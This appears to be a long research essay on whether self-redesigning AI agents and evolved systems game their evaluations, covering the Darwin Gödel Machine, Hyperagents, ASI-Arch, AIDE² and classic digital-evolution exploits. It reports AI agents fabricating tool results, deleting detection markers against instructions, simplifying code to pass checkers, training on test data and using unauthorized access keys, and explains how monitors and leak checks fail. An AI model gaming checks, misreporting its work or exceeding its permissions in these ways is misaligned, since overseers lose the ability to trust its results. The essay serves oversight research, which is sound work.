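Tool-writing raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark with 500 tasks, by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points with each of four language models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. With GPT-5, the share rose from 65.0 to 68.4 per cent and the average cost fell by one cent.

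On a subset of 60 tasks, the tool-writing agent solved 65.0 per cent without any search beforehand, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is seven tasks, and the conditions may have differed because the developers reused earlier results for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model can matter more than the scaffold. Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the original 100-line agent solved 70.6 per cent of the full set, while the best evolved agent, using an older Claude model, solved 50.0 per cent of a smaller set.

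The paper describes its agent as evolving its scaffold but also states that the method "leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged". The control loop stays the same, but a new tool counts as a change of architecture here. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes as self-improvement, so they would also ask whether the tool outlasts the task. For an overseer, the 75.4 per cent is the score of a procedure for making tools, not of a single finished agent, because the agent may have used a different set of tools on each of the 500 problems.

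### What each system can edit

The main difference between these systems is where their designers drew the boundary around the editable part.

| Part | Gödel machine (theory) | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main experiments | Hyperagents, selection experiment | *Live-SWE-agent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
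| Procedure that proposes changes | Editable | Diagnosis fixed, coding skills editable | Editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Parent selection | None | Fixed | Fixed | Editable | None |
| Evaluator | Editable after a proof | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Foundation model | None | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents also could not change the tasks or the number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues say these limits are meant to improve safety, prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and keep the runs comparable. A fixed evaluator can still depend on material that the agent controls. For example, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the log markers used to detect false reports of tool use.

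In the selection experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the boundary outwards. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent in the archive could rewrite the selection rule. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote versions of a well-known rule that adds a bonus to the scores of rarely used parents:

score + c √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the total number of children, n is the number this parent has produced, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 0.2 and N = 20, a parent with no children gets a bonus of about 0.35 and a parent with eight gets about 0.12. The second parent would need a score 0.23 higher to have an equal chance.

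The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 (0.407–0.432) with random parent selection, 0.491 (0.387–0.512) with a rule the agents could edit and 0.532 (0.384–0.586) with a rule written by people. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment showed no performance benefit from letting agents control parent selection. Doing so also adds a risk for oversight, because when the newest agent picks the parents, a fault in it can misdirect the search through the whole archive, including older versions that people have already inspected.

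### Networks that change their own weights in use

All the agents in the table that researchers have built use a foundation model with frozen weights. Another line of research lets a network's weights change while it is in use. Ren and colleagues trace it to 1991, when Schmidhuber introduced a slow network that learns to set the "fast weights" of a second network. For each input, the slow network produces two lists of numbers, k and v, and changes the fast weights W by

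W ← W + v kᵀ

Suppose W is a two-by-two table of zeros, k is (1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.2). The update changes the first column of W to 0.6 and 0.2 and leaves the second at zero. The second network will later return (0.6, 0.2) for the input (1, 0) and zeros for (0, 1), so its weights have stored a small memory.

In a self-referential weight matrix, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1993, a single network learns to modify its own weights, instead of one network modifying another's. It receives its errors or rewards as inputs, and what it has learned so far therefore affects how it will learn next. Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022.

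Google's researchers call Hope, their 2025 design for language models, a self-modifying architecture. Parts of the network serve as memories whose weights change as the model processes text, some often and others rarely.

Under the definition at the start, neither design changes its architecture while it runs. Both change only their weights, as in ordinary training, except that the changes happen during use. In the example, W has four weights before and after the update, with the same connections and the same update formula. Hope likewise keeps the layers and memory blocks its engineers chose.

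Treating a matrix's control of its own updates as redesign would make the definition far too broad. Ren and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in ordinary language models has an effect equivalent to temporary weight changes as the model reads a text. If such changes counted as redesign, almost every chatbot would redesign itself in every conversation. One could still object that the line is arbitrary, because an agent that rewrites its own Python code counts as redesigning itself even though the program that runs Python stays the same. The matrix is like the code, and the fixed formula that updates it is like the program that runs the code. This analogy is fair, and it shows that weights can perform some of the functions of a program.

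For an overseer, it matters more whether the new weights last. If the system restores the original weights after each conversation, every user starts with the tested version. If it keeps the new weights, two copies with the same architecture can drift apart as they process different texts, and a record of structural changes would not show the difference.

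## Which surprising results from digital evolution are relevant?

Agents that rewrite their own code are recent, but since the 1990s researchers have let automated processes change the structure of programs, circuits and simulated animals, often with surprising results. Most accounts of these results spread by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which the journal *Artificial Life* published in 2020. They sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that runs copying, mutation and selection inside a computer, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions they received.

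The collection has four categories. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the second, candidates scored well because of a bug in the software or hardware. The third contains valid solutions that exceeded the researcher's expectations, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in biology.

A story is relevant to overseeing self-redesigning systems if it involves a system whose structure evolved or a candidate that affected its own evaluation. The story about evolved dance music in the collection meets neither condition. The cases below meet at least one, except for an exploit in the video game Q\*bert, which is useful as a comparison.

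### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a platform on which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program that performs certain logical tasks runs faster, so it copies itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. He therefore made the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

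Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied faster than their parents in the main environment.

The filter deleted every faster mutant except those that happened to be slow on the test inputs, so it selected for programs that were slow on those inputs and fast otherwise. This doesn't require a program to understand that someone is testing it.

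Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. One that performed it 90 per cent of the time had only a 10 per cent chance, but if the same mutation arose 20 times, the chance that at least one of those mutants would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Because the system tested programs only when they mutated, exact copies of a program that passed would face no further test.

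Ofria's successful fix was to track copying rates along each line of descent and delete any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This meant he no longer relied on a single measurement in a separate environment, a reliance that also weakens tests of present-day language models when the models recognise that they are being tested.

### Robots whose bodies changed the simulation

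In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved simulated soft robots made of several materials. Evolution determined the robots' bodies, including their number of cells, and selection favoured those that moved well. Lehman and colleagues describe what went wrong in this work.

A physics simulator advances in small time steps, and shorter steps give more accurate results but take more computation. To save computation, this simulator set the step length by the number of cells in the robot, using shorter steps for larger robots on the assumption that they were less stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which gave the robots energy with no physical source. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across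 the ground.

A cell moving downwards at one metre per second can sink up to one millimetre before the next check if the step is one millisecond, and up to ten millimetres if the step is ten milliseconds. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return 100 times the energy.

The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. No robot could edit the simulator, but each robot's structure affected how precisely the simulator tested it. The same weakness could arise in any evaluator that adapts its tests to the candidates, for example one that gives larger networks fewer test cases to save time.

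### Programs that deleted the right answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code. Its fitness function usually counts how many tests a candidate passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

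In a related experiment, researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

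The deletion also gave the other candidates perfect scores. Someone who inspected only one of these candidates might have found nothing in its code that touched the files, because a different program had deleted them. Selection also could no longer favour working programs, because broken ones got the same score.

In a third case, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and programs evolved that stayed under the limit by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually solved all these problems and led to properly repaired programs.

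A candidate can also disable part of its evaluation without changing any files. In a 1997 university class, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. An evolved neural network won many games by playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The wins were counted correctly, but they no longer measured how well the network played.

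### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some with a somersault.

A creature could score well by falling over because the test was short. If a rigid tower topples without its foot slipping, its centre ends up half the tower's height to one side. If the score is based on the centre's movement, a tower 20 metres tall averages one metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither has to be able to walk. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

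Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest.

Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, they turned out to be a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. A one-metre pole that flips over like this scores about one metre without jumping. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third version of the score.

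In both cases the creature's body was part of the exploit. If Sims had fixed the bodies and evolved only the networks, no creature could have evolved a taller body to score higher by falling. A measure that works for the designs its author has in mind can fail when the search can produce others.

### Networks that ignored the food

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied whether evolved networks could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network decided whether to eat each item in a series, and received a reward signal after eating food or a punishment signal after eating poison. Its score was the amount of food eaten minus the amount of poison. Mutations could add, remove and move connections, but the number and layout of the neurons were fixed.

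Lehman and colleagues report that in an early version of one experiment, some networks scored well with almost no connections, even though they ignored most of the information about what was in front of them. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by reversing its response after each reward. The researchers couldn't detect this from the score, and discovered it because the networks' structure looked too simple for the task.

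Ellefsen and colleagues fixed the problem by randomising the order of the items, and the published paper describes this corrected design. Each season has two nutritious and two poisonous items, and the network encounters all four once a day. During evolution, they tested each network in four lifetimes with different random conditions, and they tested the final networks in 80.

Randomising the order greatly weakened the shortcut but did not quite remove it. After one nutritious item, two of the three items left that day are poisonous, so the next item has a two-thirds chance of being poisonous. A network that could always identify the previous item and always predicted the opposite would be right about 62 per cent of the time. That is above chance but far below the 100 per cent it would get from strict alternation.

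### A circuit that needed its unconnected parts

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange with software. Each circuit used 100 cells in a corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits set the cells' functions and their connections to their neighbours. Mutation and crossover changed the bits, and Thompson tested all 50 circuits in each generation on the real chip.

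The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none, and each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time a tone by itself. In each test, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was

F = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst, and each sum covers the five bursts of that tone. The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the tones. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a plain connection from input to output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

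The run took two to three weeks. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell, held its output at a constant value and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Only 32 cells mattered, but some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant still severely impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell later wrote in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the timing depended on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, the small amount of charge that wires and components store unintentionally.

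In Thompson's search, holding certain cells constant lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but the combined loss was noticeable once all of them were held constant. Thompson had to check these cells himself, sometimes watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. An overseer who approves a series of changes because each one has no measurable effect can miss a decline in the same way.

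The circuit was less fragile than retellings often suggest. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree Celsius range it had been exposed to during evolution, and made occasional errors when he warmed or cooled it further. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

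Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that he later created such a controlled environment, which he called the Evolvatron. Chips still differ enough to matter. When Whitley and colleagues loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of one model, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a difference of almost 6 per cent. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on a chip of the same family and again produced a working tone discriminator.

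### An oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell describe a similar experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Evolution chose the connections, and the goal was a circuit that produced a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is the frequency wanted, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples. The constant k sets the importance of frequency relative to strength. In early trials, random circuits almost never oscillated, so the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise.

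Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had picked up radio waves from nearby computers, with the printed tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial, and amplified them. The radio signal earned a good score because sampling lasted only two milliseconds, and the signal was steady enough for that long.

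Some circuits in earlier experiments even depended on the oscilloscope that measured them. They used it as part of an electrical path to zero volts, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it. These circuits had only ever been scored with the oscilloscope attached. An agent that evolves with a monitor attached could likewise come to depend on it, for example if the monitor's log is the only place the agent can look up what it has already done.

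### Structure that looks wrong but works

Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which some inputs form an address that selects which of the other inputs to pass on. The system evolved sets of rules and scored each on its correct answers. One set seemed to contain too few rules to solve the problem, so the researchers suspected a fault in the scoring, but when they tested the set on every possible input, all its answers were correct.

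The rules worked because the program applied them in a fixed order, which supplied some of the missing conditions. Suppose a circuit should return input B if the address is 1 and input A otherwise. For two rules to work in any order, each needs a condition: "if the address is 1, return B" and "if the address is 0, return A". If the program always tries the first rule first, the second can be just "return A". The shorter version is correct in that program, but it fails if another program applies the rules in the opposite order. Hodjat had no error to fix, though anyone who reused the rules elsewhere would have to test them again.

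Testing every input settled the question because three address inputs and eight data inputs give only 2¹¹, or 2,048, cases. An overseer who finds an odd structure in a language model or a coding agent cannot test every input.

Some evolved structure is unnecessary, like the extra nodes in NEAT's XOR networks. Some of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin that seemed carefully placed but was the remains of a large block that had begun to hinder swimming. Mutations in his system could shrink and move body parts but never delete them, so evolution shrank the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

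Evolved computer programs often accumulate code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. This code doesn't improve a program's own score, but mutations in it are harmless, so a program with a lot of it is more likely to have offspring that work as well as it does. Bloat also slows the search for better programs, because fewer mutations change what a program does.

In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, hoping for better results. Because mutations usually do more harm than good in the short term, the rate evolved to zero, which prevented later improvement. Hyperagents face a related risk if they evaluate their change procedure only by its immediate results.

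### Why the Q\*bert exploit is weaker evidence

One of the best-known exploits in the collection comes from a team at the University of Freiburg, which used an evolutionary method to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, with the game score as the measure of success. The network finished the first level with a sequence of moves that triggered a bug and stopped the game from advancing. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. The developers of a version of the game had not known about the bug.

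The method changed only the network's weights, so the exploit provides no evidence about changes of architecture. It does show that a system can find a serious loophole without changing its architecture. The exploit is a good example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without achieving what its designers intended. The network arguably affected its own evaluation by triggering the bug, but it did so with ordinary moves in the game, while the candidate in the repair experiment deleted the answers that the scoring code needed.

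The comparison also helps with the other cases, because even when a system's structure evolved, its exploit may have been possible without that change.

| Case | What evolved | Did a candidate interfere with its evaluation? | Did the result need a change of structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's programs | Program code | Yes, by stopping during the test | Yes |
| Soft robots (Cheney and colleagues) | Body | Yes, body size set the simulator's precision | Yes |
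| Deleted answer files | Program code | Yes, directly | Yes |
| Sims's and Krcah's creatures | Body and network | No | Yes |
| Food networks (Ellefsen and colleagues) | Connections and weights | No | Probably not |
| Tone circuit (Thompson) | Cell functions and connections | No | Yes |
| Hodjat's rules | Rules | No | Yes |
| Q\*bert | Weights only | Only by triggering a bug in the game | No |

The networks that ignored the food could probably have done so with a fixed structure, by setting most of their weights close to zero. The programs could only evolve by changing their structure, because evolution could change nothing but their code. The soft robots and the falling creatures are the clearest evidence that freedom to change structure makes additional exploits possible, because a different body gave them an advantage that a different controller could not have.

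### How much a collection of surprises can prove

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they suggest that the most common cause is probably a mismatch between the score and the goal. Their own experience may support this, but their collection of stories can't, because they asked for surprising stories and then picked a "greatest hits" from the replies. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so ten stories could come from 20 experiments in which half went wrong, or from 1,000 in which 1 per cent did. The organisers chose 32 of 90 submissions, which shows only how selective they were. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

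The stories also depend on what researchers remembered and chose to submit, and everyone behind a selected story became a co-author. The organisers say the collection was fact-checked, and many of the cases had been published earlier, but the later summary differs from Thompson's measurements, which shows that details can change in retelling.

The collection is also biased in the other direction, because a story could enter it only if someone had noticed the problem. Ofria saw copying rates rise when they should have stayed level, Krcah saw a nearly tenfold jump in scores, and the GenProg researchers saw perfect programs appear all at once. An exploit that raised a score by 2 per cent would have looked like ordinary progress, and the researchers might have published it as such.

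Some of the surprises were good results, such as Hodjat's rules. In another case from the collection, digital organisms had to follow a trail of food but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too far, but one evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. A strange structure or an unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong.

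These cases are most useful for refuting claims that something cannot happen. Thompson's circuit is enough to refute the assumption that an inspector can safely ignore parts with no connection to the output, and the soft robots refute the assumption that an evaluator is safe because candidates can't edit it. To estimate how often such things happen, researchers would have to report every run, including the uneventful ones. Bird and Layzell come closest among these cases, reporting 10 successes in 20 runs, but they don't say how many runs produced a radio.

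## When do systems that redesign themselves game their score?

The cases from digital evolution prove that a system can exploit its score by changing its structure. They don't settle whether freedom to change structure gives a system more ways to do so. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An evaluator sees a system only through an interface, such as its outputs, its logs or the files it leaves behind.
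2. The system's architecture determines what can pass through that interface.
3. A search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, whatever produced those scores.

If all three are true, a search that may change the architecture can find exploits that a search over weights alone cannot.

Few people would dispute the premise about interfaces. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that an evaluation's tasks and scoring functions must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming, and that this is especially hard with agents that can write and run code. Sometimes an evaluator can see everything that matters through the interface, as when Hodjat's team tested a set of rules on all 2,048 possible inputs. But an evaluator of a language model or a coding agent sees only a small sample of its behaviour.

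### A layer that reads the next token

Language-model design provides a clear example of an exploit that depends on architecture. During training, a model reads a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position. The loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The right token is already in the passage, one position further on, so the architecture has to stop the model from reading it. A standard attention layer does this with a causal mask, which limits the layer's output at position t to

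yₜ = Σ aₜₛ vₛ, summed over s ≤ t

Here vₛ carries information from the token at position s, and aₜₛ is the attention weight that position t gives it. The sum stops at t, so no choice of weights can bring in the token at t + 1.

Suppose a search program replaces this layer with one that computes yₜ = vₜ₊₁. In "the cat sat down", the new layer copies "sat", the token the model is supposed to predict, into the position of "cat", and the rest of the network only has to output it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.01, which would make it look far better than DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch tried to improve. DeltaNet had a loss of 4.57 in the smallest trials, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 per cent for the right token.

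It would also be useless for generating text. A model writes one token at a time, so after "the cat sat" there is no next token to copy. The layer passes on nothing about the words already written, so the model can only guess.

This fault becomes a risk when a program can write new layers as code. Some other methods of changing an architecture can't produce it. Adding neurons to a masked layer leaves the mask in place, and a search like DARTS can't create a leak if every operation it can choose from is causal.

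### How architecture searches catch the leak

Genesys tests each design for leaks before training it at any scale. For every position t in a sequence, its checker changes the tokens after t and checks whether the outputs up to t change. If "sat" becomes "ran", the copying layer's output at "cat" changes when it should stay the same. Cheng and colleagues list causality among the requirements that their agents found difficult, so a leak can be an ordinary programming error rather than an attempt to cheat.

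The test can miss a leak if it runs only on a model with untrained weights, as the description of Genesys suggests it does. The leaked token might pass through a weight that starts at zero, like the outgoing weight of a new neuron in function-preserving growth. Changing the next token would then have no effect during the test, but training could later make the weight nonzero and let the token through. Repeating the test on the trained model would catch this.

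Xu and colleagues describe training and benchmarking new architectures as "vulnerable to reward hacking". ASI-Arch checks for leaks at several points. Before training, automated code analysis and a language model review the causal mask. During training, a monitor stops any run with an abnormally low loss, and afterwards the system applies its limit of 10 per cent below the baseline. Designs that advance to 340 million parameters then face a stricter test, which changes later tokens and checks that the model's internal values at earlier positions stay the same.

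The loss limit alone would miss small leaks. With a baseline of 4.57, it discards designs with a loss below about 4.12. Suppose a fault exposes the next token at one position in 20, cutting the loss there to 0.01, and the model otherwise performs like DeltaNet. Its average loss is 0.95 × 4.57 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 4.34, only 5 per cent below the baseline. The lowest loss among the 105 designs that Xu and colleagues selected was 4.31, so the faulty design would look like one of the best valid ones.

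The stricter test should catch such a design, but only after the first stage of the search. Until then, it could serve as a parent and pass the fault to its descendants. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which automates research on architectures, training data and training algorithms, also tests its attention designs for leaks.

Agents can game the checks as well as the score. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes wrote a simplified version of the proposed design to pass the checker, so they did not use GPT-4o to write code in this comparison of models. Even if the simplified design was causal, its score would have measured a different idea from the one proposed.

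### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment

Zhang and colleagues encountered gaming while trying to correct a fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no tests had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a blog post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, the invented results became part of the agent's later input, and the agent treated them as evidence that its code had passed.

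The researchers gave the system a new score and asked it to solve the problem. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point on a task if it avoided invented tool use, and if it earned that point, it could earn a second by using tools in every call to Claude. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it used a tool. The scoring code searched Claude's text for the same markers. Finding them there meant that Claude had imitated the log instead of calling a tool.

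Over 150 iterations, the system produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which is the average for 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, including deleting invented results from Claude's text when no tool had run. Deleting them prevents the agent from relying on false results later, though it could also look like hiding the evidence. Zhang and colleagues count the improvement as legitimate but incomplete.

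Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It recorded tool use in a new format that left out the markers the scoring code needed to detect invented tool use, although it had been instructed not to change them. The code then reported no invented tool use, but the problem remained. A comment in the agent's code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, which a hurried reviewer could mistake for routine tidying.

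This case fits the argument closely because the score depended on the log, the agent could edit the code that determined what the log contained, and the exploit scored higher than the honest solution.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, but give no counts to show how much more frequent. Agents could still game the score with the functions hidden, because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent.

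### Systems that game their score without redesigning themselves

The main objection to the argument is that systems with fixed architectures game their scores too. The network that exploited a bug in Q\*bert changed only its weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a similar finding by METR, which evaluates AI models. On a set of research-engineering tasks, some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work, and they did so without redesigning themselves.

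Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, from February 2025, used language models and evolution to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not verify them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

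The AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels that should compute the same function as the code they replaced, so it was not changing a network's architecture. It was not rewriting its own scaffold either. The case supports the premises about interfaces and selection, but it doesn't show whether changing an architecture adds exploits.

The same is true of several cases from 2026 in which agents did training research. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark. Some agents trained the model on the test questions. Others downloaded an already trained version, or generated training data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. The best agent reached 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official trained versions, so an agent could more than double the best score by submitting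 an official version. *BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests that several of PostTrainBench's explicit rules appear to have been added in response to cheating in early experiments.

In their survey, Ren and colleagues judge that, in software engineering, updating a model's weights is more vulnerable to reward hacking than changing its scaffold. This is not an experimental result, but it counts against treating architecture changes as the main danger.

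The objection is stronger for agents than for networks. A new layer can let a masked network read the next token, which ordinary training cannot do. An agent that can run code may already be able to reach the evaluator's files or memory, so letting it edit its own scaffold adds fewer new ways to game its score. It still adds some, since Agent 114 could remove the markers only because it could edit the code that wrote them.

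### Does freedom to change structure make gaming more common?

New structures can add exploits without increasing gaming, because they also make better honest solutions possible. Suppose that with a fixed structure the best honest system scores 60 and the best exploit scores 70, so the search picks the exploit. If new structures add an honest system that scores 80 and an exploit that scores 75, the search picks the honest system. However, an exploit that disables a check may earn the maximum score, as agent 114's did, and then an honest system can at best tie with it.

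To measure how self-redesign affects gaming, researchers would need to give two groups of agents the same language model, tasks, budget and evaluator, let only one group change its structure, and count the exploits in each. No study has done this. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs with three language models and five agent configurations, but its agents optimise GPU kernels and algorithms, not their own structure.

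*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-analyses the Darwin Gödel Machine ablation in which the original agent made every edit. It confirms that self-editing produced working agents more often, but it doesn't count exploits. The agents' structure also changed whether or not they edited themselves.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines published runs of five systems. A language model checked each iteration for tampering, such as a line of code that overwrites a measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. Four of the systems search for better agent code or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits its task files and shared settings but does not evolve its own harness.

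| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs of new agents | 84.6 |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the change procedure | 73.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1 |
| ScientistOne | Task files and shared settings | 29.6 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3 |

Three of the four self-improving systems have much higher rates than ScientistOne, as the argument predicts, but AFlow has a lower rate. The systems also differ in their tasks, the length of their runs and the size of their changes, so the table can't isolate the effect of structural freedom. Wang and colleagues left out baseline and ablation runs, some of which would have allowed closer comparisons.

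The rates don't measure gaming directly either. The audit counts an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule of sound evaluation or record-keeping, whether or not it raised the score. The auditing model also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. If its errors were independent, an iteration with ten such harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false finding. A system that makes large changes would therefore look worse than one that makes small changes, even if neither tampered. The true effect may be smaller. Wang and colleagues matched each planted harmless edit to a tampering edit in the same place, and ordinary edits may be easier to recognise as harmless.

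The audit gives better evidence that tampering can last. The best agents at the end of the runs had an average of 5.2 findings in hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some dating from the first ten iterations. An agent with a fixed scaffold that cheats on one task can start the next with the same code, but if a self-modifying agent writes the exploit into its scaffold, its descendants inherit it. Inheritance alone doesn't show that the tampering helped those agents win, since selection can also keep edits that don't affect the score.

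The most direct evidence against the argument comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their system, AIDE², rewrote a research agent's code for eight days and accepted seven improvements. The agent saw one set of scores while working on a task, but the system chose between versions of the agent using scores on private data.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a type of task that the search had not used. Agents wrote GPU kernels and saw how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three networks to measure how much of the speedup remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and network, the reward-hacking rate was 55 per cent for the original agent, 39 per cent for a version from the middle of the run and 32 per cent for the final version. An agent that people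 had developed over two years also had a rate of 39 per cent.

A system can therefore change its structure repeatedly and game its score less. But the final agent's lead over the human-designed one amounts to only about three of the 38 combinations, and the figures come from a single line of descent. The study also didn't test selecting agents on visible scores, so it can't show how much the private scores contributed. Another possible cause is an instruction that the final agent included whenever it asked a model for code, stating that private data would determine the score.

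The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent's new code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair seems sensible, and it probably also raised the agent's score. But it means that code inside the agent could change how the evaluator behaved, so a different patch could have dishonestly inflated the score.

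## What do test results still show after the architecture has changed?

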